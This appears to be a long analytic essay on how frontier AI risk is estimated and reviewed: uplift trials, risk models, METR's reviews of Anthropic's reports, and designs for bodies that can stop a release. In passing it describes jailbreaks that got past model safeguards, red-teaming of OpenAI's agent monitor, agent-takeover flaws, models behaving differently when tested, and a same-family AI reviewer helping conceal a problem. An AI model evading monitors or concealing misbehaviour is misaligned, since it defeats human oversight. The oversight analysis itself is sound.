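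Time limits on testing make safeguards look stronger than they are. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement, but that they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. A red team that stopped after an hour would have found no universal jailbreak in the newer model, and a reader could easily conclude that none existed. Someone planning a weapon over several months would have time to find the jailbreak that the red team missed.

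### A trial with 153 novices

An accurate test of a model's ability does not measure harm, because a person may not manage to use that ability. In 2025, leading models outperformed experts on written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such models helped beginners in a real laboratory.

One trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and were trained only in safety and in using AI.

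Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate without AI, so the result is consistent with AI either greatly lowering that rate or more than doubling it.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated the improvement at about 1.4 times, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

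A developer who looked only at written tests could have greatly overestimated what a novice would achieve with these models. That is a strong argument for trials like this one, but they take a lot of laboratory time. This one would take nearly 24,000 hours if every participant attended all 39 four-hour sessions, and it was still too small to settle the main question. Researchers would need roughly 560 people, almost four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6% to 12%.

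The result also dates quickly. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, four weeks after first saying that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. A trial with eight weeks of laboratory work would not have fitted into those four weeks, even with participants ready on the first day. Developers could instead run trials continually on the newest model and use the results to learn how scores on written tests relate to performance in the laboratory. They would still have to guess whether that relationship holds for the next model.

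### What developers use instead of a counted rate

Developers cannot count catastrophes that have not happened, so they rely on judgement, with varying amounts of structure. In an expert elicitation, specialists estimate a quantity, such as a novice's chance of success, and usually get to revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. (This is separate from eliciting a model's abilities.) Expert elicitation is often the only way to fill a gap, but the result depends on how the developer combines the estimates. If five experts give chances of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 2.4%, the median is 1% and the geometric mean is 0.4%. A developer that picks the method after seeing the estimates can therefore change the reported risk sixfold.

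Expert estimates can therefore support a release when even the highest risk estimate would be acceptable. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, as in this example, the disagreement is more informative than any average.

A quantitative risk model breaks the question into steps. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has built such models for cyberattacks. They start with the number of attackers, follow an attack through its stages to the damage, and include estimates of how much AI changes each part. A much simpler version, with invented figures, looks like this:

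| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100 | 150 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 50% | 70% |
| Chance of then taking over key systems | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then avoiding detection | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then causing lasting damage | 25% | 25% |
| Successful attacks a year | 1 | 3.9 |
| Yearly damage, at $20 million an attack | $20 million | $79 million |

The AI adds about $59 million of damage a year, but this total is sensitive to errors in the inputs. If all six inputs in the second column (the number of attempts, the four chances and the damage per attack) are twice as high as they should be, the total is 64 times too high. If each is too high or too low by a factor of two at random, the errors partly cancel, and the total is typically off by a factor of five or six.

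Comparisons between safeguards are more reliable than estimates of total damage. Suppose a filter lowers the chance of avoiding detection from 30% to 20%. That cuts the damage by a third, whether there are 150 attempts a year or 1,500, as long as the filter doesn't change how many people try. A risk model like this can help a developer choose between safeguards or see which estimate most needs better evidence. It is much less useful for showing that total damage is low enough for release.

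Most developers rely mainly on proxies with a safety margin, such as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have reached the alert threshold for helping people with few resources develop weapons of mass destruction. The company took precautions while still evaluating the risk.

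A score well below a capability threshold can justify releasing a weak model without special safeguards. The margin has to allow for better prompting, better tools and any ability the model hides during testing, and only the first two are easy to estimate. Once a model is past the threshold, the score no longer helps much because it doesn't measure how well the safeguards work.

Plain-language ratings, such as Anthropic's "very low" and "low", are the easiest to read but the hardest to check. They can summarise a detailed argument and show that a risk has gone up since the last report. But if one reader takes "low" to mean 0.1% a year and another 1%, the first would expect about a 1% chance of disaster over ten years and the second nearly 10%. A rating should not decide a release unless the company has defined it in advance or the decision-maker has read the argument behind it.

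### Numerical risk limits

With a numerical limit, a developer would have to state how much risk it will accept before knowing which model the limit might block. Critics could then dispute its estimates, and a government could combine the risks across companies. If five developers each accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 5%. Each company might consider its own share small, but it is hard to imagine a government approving that total for any other industry.

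The main objection is that nobody can measure the risk well enough to know whether a model meets the limit. Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues give example limits ranging from 0.1% during the approved period to one in ten million a year. Careful argument might show that a model meets a limit near 0.1%, but one in ten million is so strict that the choice of assumptions would decide the result.

A limit also gives the developer a reason to push its estimates down. In the cyberattack model above, lowering each of the six inputs by 30% would cut the estimated damage by 88%, and each change would look like a reasonable difference of opinion. The total also leaves out any threat nobody thought of. A company that is proud of meeting its limit may be less alert to such threats than one that admits it has no reliable number.

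These are strong objections to treating a number as proof of safety, but a verbal rating such as "low" is just as uncertain, and readers have a harder time seeing the uncertainty. The developer should state a limit and give its estimate as a range. If even the optimistic end of the range is above the limit, the developer should not release the model. If the whole range is below the limit, the estimate is one argument for release, but the decision-maker still has to ask what the estimate leaves out.

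Release decisions are hard when the estimated range runs from well below the limit to well above it, which will probably be common for the most capable models. A rule based only on the best guess would allow many of these releases, while one based only on the worst plausible figure would block most of them. Companies should choose between these rules before they have the estimates.

British nuclear guidelines restricted how reliable anyone could claim safety-critical software to be. An AI rule could similarly set the lowest probability that a developer may claim from judgement alone. If that floor were one in 1,000 and the limit were one in a million, the developer would have to find better evidence or add safeguards that don't depend on the same judgement, rather than ask its own staff to be more confident.

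## Having the case reviewed by others

A developer's own staff write the safety case, choose the evidence for it and estimate whatever they can't measure. They usually believe the result, but their confidence gives other people little reason to accept it. Safety engineers learned this from accidents that happened even though the paperwork was complete, including the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006.

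### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped during the refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traced the danger to design changes made decades earlier.

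The aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence drew up between 2001 and 2005, rated the danger from the duct as tolerable. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as a formality. When BAE presented the work as finished, it had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and it did not tell its customer how many there were. The defence company QinetiQ, the project's independent adviser, supported BAE's work without properly reading the reports.

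Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them much shorter and rename them "risk cases". Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the task of showing that a system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people given this task will look for evidence that the system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't (confirmation bias). She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm, starting early enough to change the design.

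Even honest people can show confirmation bias. For example, the staff Anthropic asked to reconsider their survey answers about Claude Opus 4.6 may well have misread the question. But if a developer rechecks only the unwelcome answers, every correction will make the model look safer.

One reply to Leveson is that the writer can look for defeaters and list the unanswered ones in the case. This helps, but the writer still decides which defeaters to look for. A developer can also assign someone to argue that the model is unsafe, with the same access to evidence, and have the decision-maker read both arguments. It should pick someone who really doubts that the model is safe. In experiments that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, people who really disagreed with a group stimulated more original thinking than people assigned to play devil's advocate.

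The third reply is to have different people write and review the case. The Nimrod project nominally separated these roles, so separation alone isn't enough. The reviewers also need time to read the evidence, a clear list of questions, and a reason to care if they miss something.

There is little evidence that any of this prevents accidents. Leveson complained that papers on safety cases mostly offered opinions or instructions, with no data on whether the method worked. Major accidents are also too rare to settle the question quickly. If safety cases cut an industry's average from two per decade to one, the chance of a decade with no accidents would rise from about 14% to 37%. Even a decade without accidents would therefore be only weak evidence that safety cases work.

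### The terms of a review

A company that wants a useful review has to decide who will do it, what they will see, how long they will have, which questions they must answer, what they may publish and what happens if they disagree. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has rules for all of these except the last.

The policy requires an external review of a Risk Report only if two conditions hold. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The public version must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The CEO, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission, can each decide that a report is significantly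 redacted. The trust can also request a review at any time. An April revision gave it that power and the power to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

The first condition is the weaker part of the rule, because a developer that underestimates its model will also conclude that the estimate needs no outside check. A trigger that is easier to measure would avoid this. For example, the rule could require outside review of every report, or of any report on a model that beats its predecessor by a set margin.

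Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and must have reasons to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also must not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at the company. The rule doesn't mention friends, former colleagues or people who hope to work there, but it does advise against using teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on companies like Anthropic.

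The reviewers get the full report, except for anything Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. Since July, the company has been able to divide the report among several reviewers, as long as at least one reads each section. This makes it easier to find experts, but it may mean that no outsider reads the whole argument and can notice if one section undermines another.

The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve Anthropic's report before the board and the trust get it. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, so a review can end about five weeks after the decision it concerns. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later require this.

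Reviewers must say whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, which key claims they disagree with and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also judge whether the redactions are justified and whether any hidden material matters to their disagreements. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

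If a reviewer says the risk is much higher than stated in the report, the policy does not require Anthropic to change its plans or even reply. The company hopes reviewers' judgements will influence the public and its own staff, at least 200 of whom receive the unredacted report. Pressure from these groups may work, but slowly, and users may already have the model by then. A simple improvement would be to finish the review before the release decision and have the CEO answer each serious objection in writing.

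### What METR found

Most public experience with these reviews comes from METR, whose staff have reviewed Anthropic's reports since 2025. The first was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR was pleased with the arrangement, but warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

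In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and found its evidence generally clear. The review came out 29 days after the date of the report version it covered, and by then the model was already on sale.

The May review, which found Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate, took longer. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Anthropic planned to correct the report, so METR published one review of the original and another that allowed for the expected changes. This is good practice, because readers of a corrected report would otherwise not know how weak the first version was.

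Anthropic's August 2026 report was a harder test. In public, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

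The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. But Anthropic's threshold was a doubling, so the public wording placed the company below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If they had, the rule on mandatory review should have applied to the August report, provided that the public version was significantly redacted.

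The review appeared on 5 November, at least 83 days after the August report. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and four days later it published the system card for Mythos 5.2. So METR's correction concerned models Anthropic had already replaced.

### The redacted evidence

The same day, METR published a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which it made its own estimate from internal data rather than only checking a company report. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 instead of 2. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

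Readers can check only part of this. The main public measure is an index that combines many benchmarks. Progress on it since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, though other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR relied more on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

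That is a serious reason, especially if faster progress is itself the danger. But it means the public has to trust METR's judgement of how close Anthropic is to its own threshold. METR could at least list what it had seen but could not describe, which shows readers where the argument has gaps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. A government body that can read the secret evidence would be a better check than a public report with its main evidence removed.

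Secrecy was a problem in some reviews, but not in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Information about whether agents might escape control is probably less useful to a rival than information about how to train better models.

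### How independent the reviewers are

The terms of METR's work for Anthropic have varied a lot within a few months. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.1 before its September release. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Six of them received company equipment and office space, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can still require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Five days after the announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They had taken it on before the announcement and did not have the new access.

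| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1 before release | The model for ten business days, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| October review of the misalignment section | The internal Risk Report only | Could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
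| November assessment of research speed | Internal data over eleven weeks and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Could redact non-public information |
| Staff working inside Anthropic from October | Internal tools, with nearly the same access as the company's own risk team | Can require some redactions but can't veto the risk analysis |

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, even though its policy commits it to giving reviewers in its full process much more freedom to publish. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften the draft before the company sees it, and a list of redactions wouldn't show that.

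Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but bank supervisors have a regulator's legal powers behind them.

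Gyges wrote this in September, and some later events support the criticism. METR's November assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other research, and METR could not insist on it. METR also acknowledged that it could later lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

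Even so, METR criticised the redactions and contradicted Anthropic's public wording on a sensitive subject days before the company sold shares to the public. Apart from free use of Anthropic's models, METR took no payment from the company for the assessment. This is decent evidence that the reviewers were candid, but it doesn't answer the point about authority. Anthropic has begun working with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture. If several of them can do the same work, a company will find it harder to drop the most critical one.

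*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a different problem, that companies make few safety claims clear enough for anyone to verify. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and good results on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on it. The dispute over the August report supports Cotra's point. METR could challenge "not yet by a factor of 2" because it contained a number, but could have done little to challenge "significantly faster".

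Reviewers can also test a safeguard instead of reading about it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents, and found some. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. A review of OpenAI's written description of the monitor might have found nothing wrong.

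### Testing before release

Tests before release can reach the decision-maker in time, but the testers have to work quickly. METR (2026) shared its observations about Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them nearly seven weeks later, on 9 November. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. By publication, METR had learned much more from its work inside the company, and it referred readers to the newer assessment.

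Government institutes do similar tests, and may know about attack methods that private testers don't. In November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the British and American AI safety institutes published results from tests they had run before the release. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

Sometimes the results lead to a quick repair. In 2025, OpenAI gave the American institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, early access to an agent that could operate a computer for its users. The centre then attacked the released version. In September, OpenAI reported that the centre had found two previously unknown security flaws that could let an attacker take control of the agent, using an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

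By 2026, the British institute was also testing how models behave when they suspect they are being tested, as it did with Mythos 5.2 before release. Such results can support a safety case or refute one of its claims, but they are not a review of the whole argument. If testers find that a safeguard has become weaker, someone still has to check how much the safety case depends on it. Few published government tests cover this, and the testers may not have seen the safety case.

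### The threshold that Anthropic met

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or is expected to double, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. The policy defines a doubling as two years of normal progress in one. For example, if a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by nine, a doubled year multiplies them by 81.

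The revision of 8 July narrowed the second route. The threshold is not met if AI makes research much faster but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should capture the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. The distinction is sensible, but the company made it one week before the date of the models that METR later judged might have crossed the threshold.

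In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Anthropic said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

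The announcement did not stop any training or release. Under the policy, Anthropic must delay only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. Otherwise, the threshold triggers a set of planned measures. The company says it will collect and analyse records of all its critical AI development, run systematic alignment assessments, and improve its own red team until it is better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its public bounty programmes.

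In the list, Anthropic also promises that at least one disinterested expert party will review the Risk Reports, without saying that this depends on redactions. The formal rule is narrower because it applies only when a report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met because of future models, so it could argue that none of its current models is "highly capable" and that the formal rule does not yet apply. The text allows that reading, though it would be a poor one for a rule meant to bring in outsiders when research speeds up.

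Anthropic's next Risk Report, due by about mid-February 2027, will show which reading the company adopts. If the report relies on the kind of evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, the public version will probably count as significantly redacted.

### Whether AI can review a case

Human reviewers are scarce, and the models they review change every few months. An AI reviewer could read a 100-page report in minutes, and a developer could run it on every draft. But finding a flaw in a safety argument requires judgement about research, and AI models have so far done badly on one of the few tests of that judgement.

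In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. If each pair counts once, 60% is about 55 correct choices, while guessing would give 46 on average. A single model that guessed would get at least 55 right about 4% of the time, and the best of several guessing models would do so more often. So it isn't clear that even the best model had any skill at the task.

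Newer models did no better in a November rerun by Sarah Wang, where two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The human figure means experts often disagree about which proposal is better, so a developer should not rely on a single human reviewer either.

Reviewing a safety case differs from choosing between research proposals, and some parts of it need much less judgement. A model can check whether each cited result supports the sentence that cites it, whether the totals add up and whether conclusions are stated more confidently in the public version than in the private one. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, the kind of error an automated check could catch.

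A model can also suggest defeaters for people to judge. Suppose it produces 200 objections to a safety case, 5% of them are sound, and a person needs 20 minutes to assess each one. The team would spend about 67 hours to find ten real problems, a small burden compared with the harm that releasing an unsafe model could cause. But the team would learn nothing about the problems the model missed, so a short list of sound objections would not be evidence that the case is good.

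The AI reviewer should preferably come from a different developer. A model from the same family may miss the same problems as the model under review, and if that model is hiding something, the reviewer may have an incentive to help conceal it. Even a model from another developer may have been trained on much of the same text, including the same published arguments that such systems are safe.

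## Designing a body that can stop a release

None of these reviewers, human or AI, can stop a release. A developer that wants to give someone that power must decide what they can block, who appoints and pays them, what they can see and who can overrule them. Few AI companies have tried this, so most of the evidence comes from spacecraft, submarines, drug trials and airliners.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, went through many of these choices for AI companies. They found only one ethics board whose decisions were binding on the company, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, not on new products.

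### Approval or veto

Under an approval rule, a release waits until the body approves it, while under a veto rule it goes ahead unless the body blocks it. The difference matters most when the body is unsure, because doubt stops the release only under an approval rule.

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. They relied on a computer model designed for debris 400 times smaller. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The board held that operations must be proved safe, and that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof".

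AI test results are often as ambiguous as the evidence those engineers had. A veto rule also rewards a developer for handing over evidence late, since the body then has less time to find a reason to object, whereas an approval rule rewards handing it over early. But a body that has to approve every minor update will soon approve most of them without reading much. It seems sensible to require approval for any model that is in a high-risk tier or has weaker safeguards than before, and to allow only a veto over the rest.

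The US Navy requires several approvals to certify a submarine's safety. In April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank with 129 people on board, probably after a pipe joint failed. Within two months the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies that a submarine can keep water out and recover if some gets in. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that the manager responsible for cost and schedule presents the evidence, but a technical authority and a safety office must both attend and agree. Any of the three can stop the process until somebody resolves the problem.

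A task force proposed something similar for the shuttle in 2002, with an independent safety office holding one of "three keys" to a launch. OpenAI's proposal to let each of several managers veto a training run follows the same idea. The alternative is a majority vote. Suppose three people each object to 5% of safe releases and to 70% of unsafe ones, independently of one another:

| Rule | Safe releases stopped | Unsafe releases let through |
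|---|---|---|
| Any one person can stop it | 14.3% | 2.7% |
| Two of the three must object | 0.7% | 21.6% |

If one release in 20 is unsafe, letting any one of the three people stop a release causes about 14 extra needless stops for each extra unsafe release it prevents. This is worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than 14 times as much damage as a needless delay, which is likely for the harms that put a model in a high tier. But the figures depend on the three people judging releases independently, and three managers who report to the same chief executive may not.

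### Appointment, pay and removal

NASA had a safety organisation before the Columbia accident, and people had warned for years that it wasn't independent. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office but left much of the safety staff dependent on money from the programmes they checked. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme was still in effect buying its safety services in 2003. One official in Houston held four roles across the programme, the space centre and headquarters, and was expected to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

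The board recommended a technical authority that would own the safety requirements, get its money directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. One member, Stephen Turcotte, told Warwick of FlightGlobal, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins". Under the same arrangement at an AI developer, the executive in charge of a launch could not set the body's budget, staff bonuses or share of computing power for tests.

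Even a formal separation can weaken. In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule suffered several thruster failures while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA acknowledged in February 2026 that its wish for two companies that could carry crews had influenced engineering decisions. Later that month, NASA's outside safety panel was still asking for a technical authority with assured independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders, according to *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026).

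Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when reviewers work for the company they check. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft and the agency lacks the staff. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 on a Boeing survey from 2016. Among respondents who did this certification work, 39% had perceived undue pressure and about 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

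Pressure on reviewers was only one of several causes, and the committee also found that Boeing had withheld crucial information. But a reviewer whose manager wants the aircraft certified has a reason to stay quiet. Congress responded with a law that requires the FAA to approve these reviewers and allows fines for managers who interfere with them. A developer could likewise keep expert employees on the body that can stop a release if an outside party had to approve their appointment and dismissal.

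Schuett and colleagues favour having a special committee appoint the board's first members and letting the board choose later ones. The first appointments matter, as Google found when it closed its outside AI council a week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members. A board that chooses its own successors is hard for the company to capture but may also become hard for anyone to correct, so Schuett and colleagues suggest that a powerful board needs oversight too.

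They would allow a member to be removed only for a special reason and by a special majority, and never because of a decision the member made. The body's funding should be indirect. Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust that it pays several years in advance, so it can't easily cut the budget after an unwelcome ruling. Long terms also help. The head of the US Navy's reactor programme serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast any ship's schedule. Members of an AI body should also hold no shares in the developer, and somebody needs to check that they don't. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2025) found that NASA had not properly kept some conflict-of-interest records for its own review boards.

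### Evidence and staff

A company can weaken a board without breaking any rule, by sending information late or burying the important part in a long document. Most of this is probably unplanned. During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, worried engineers sent emails that never reached the managers running the mission. Staff shortened their assessment of the foam strike to a 40-minute briefing, and then to a three-minute item at the managers' meeting. A body that hears only from management will get a similarly shortened account, so staff should be able to contact it directly without asking permission.

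A large drug trial usually has a data monitoring committee of independent doctors and statisticians, who may see evidence that the company cannot. They look at the results for each treatment group during the trial, when most of the people running it don't know which patients got the drug. The company therefore can't choose which results the committee sees. An AI developer could copy part of this by sending raw test results and incident logs to the stop body and the product team at the same time.

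Access is of little use to people who can't analyse what they get. The shuttle's safety staff had to rely on the programme for resources and detailed analysis, and they said little about the foam. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks US Air Force launches, had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited a failure rate of 2.9% for launches Aerospace verified and 14.6% for commercial launches. The two groups of launches may have had different rockets and budgets, so the checking probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

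Somebody also has to check that the evidence reaches the body. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a team inside the company that reports to the board of directors on whether its risk management works. Such a team could discover that nobody had forwarded the red team's worst results, but it would not decide on releases. Schuett warns that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on individuals who can recognise a bad practice. A later paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), discusses who should do the auditing. Using employees keeps secrets inside the company, but employees are less independent, so outside auditors may need to do some of the work.

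### Stopping rules set in advance

A data monitoring committee starts with written rules for when to recommend stopping a trial, partly because repeated checks make false positives more likely. If a drug does nothing and the committee checks the results once, using the usual 5% standard, it has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the drug works. If it checks five times during the trial, the chance rises to about 14%. A common rule therefore requires a result at the first of five checks that chance would produce about 5 times in a million. By the last check, the standard is close to the usual one. Committees often accept weaker evidence for stopping when the drug appears to be doing harm.

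In late 2006, the committee overseeing a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib counted 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in a comparison group of the same size. If the drug had no effect on deaths, the chance of a gap at least that large would be under 1%, the limit the committee had set beforehand. The committee recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer, which had spent about $800 million on the drug, ended its development the same day.

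Like most such committees, this one could only make recommendations. Pfizer could hardly have ignored its advice, though, because regulators would later have seen the deaths and asked why patients were still taking the drug. An AI company that ignores its advisory board may never have to explain why to a regulator. Advice can be enough when a regulator will review the evidence, but otherwise the board probably needs a veto.

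AI developers can keep adjusting a model until it passes a test. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a developer submits ten equally unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The body should therefore count failed attempts and ask what changed after each one.

Repeated requests also wear people down. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the more than 30 launch attempts for Starliner's crewed flight had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Central Florida Public Media, *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission*, 2026). A simple defence is to refuse to reconsider a rejected release until the developer brings new evidence.

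### Scope

Schuett and colleagues treat the release of a model as a decisive moment. Stopping a model at release is too late to address the risks of training and internal use, and by then the company has spent most of the money for developing it. A body that can also stop training can act earlier, but it has less evidence and may leave expensive computers idle. One compromise is to require the body's approval for further training or wider internal use at a few fixed points, and let it intervene between them only when an agreed warning sign appears.

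SUBSAFE applies from a submarine's design until the vessel leaves service, and whenever anyone works on a certified part, named people must sign that they have restored it. It deals only with flooding and recovery, while other offices handle fire, weapons and the reactor. An AI body could similarly follow a model from training to withdrawal but leave copyright and political bias to others. Its members could then become expert in severe risks, and critics would have less reason to accuse it of meddling.

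Withdrawing a product needs its own rule, because it's harder than delaying a release. After the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. A trigger for grounding, agreed before the first flight, would have made it harder for the agency to wait.

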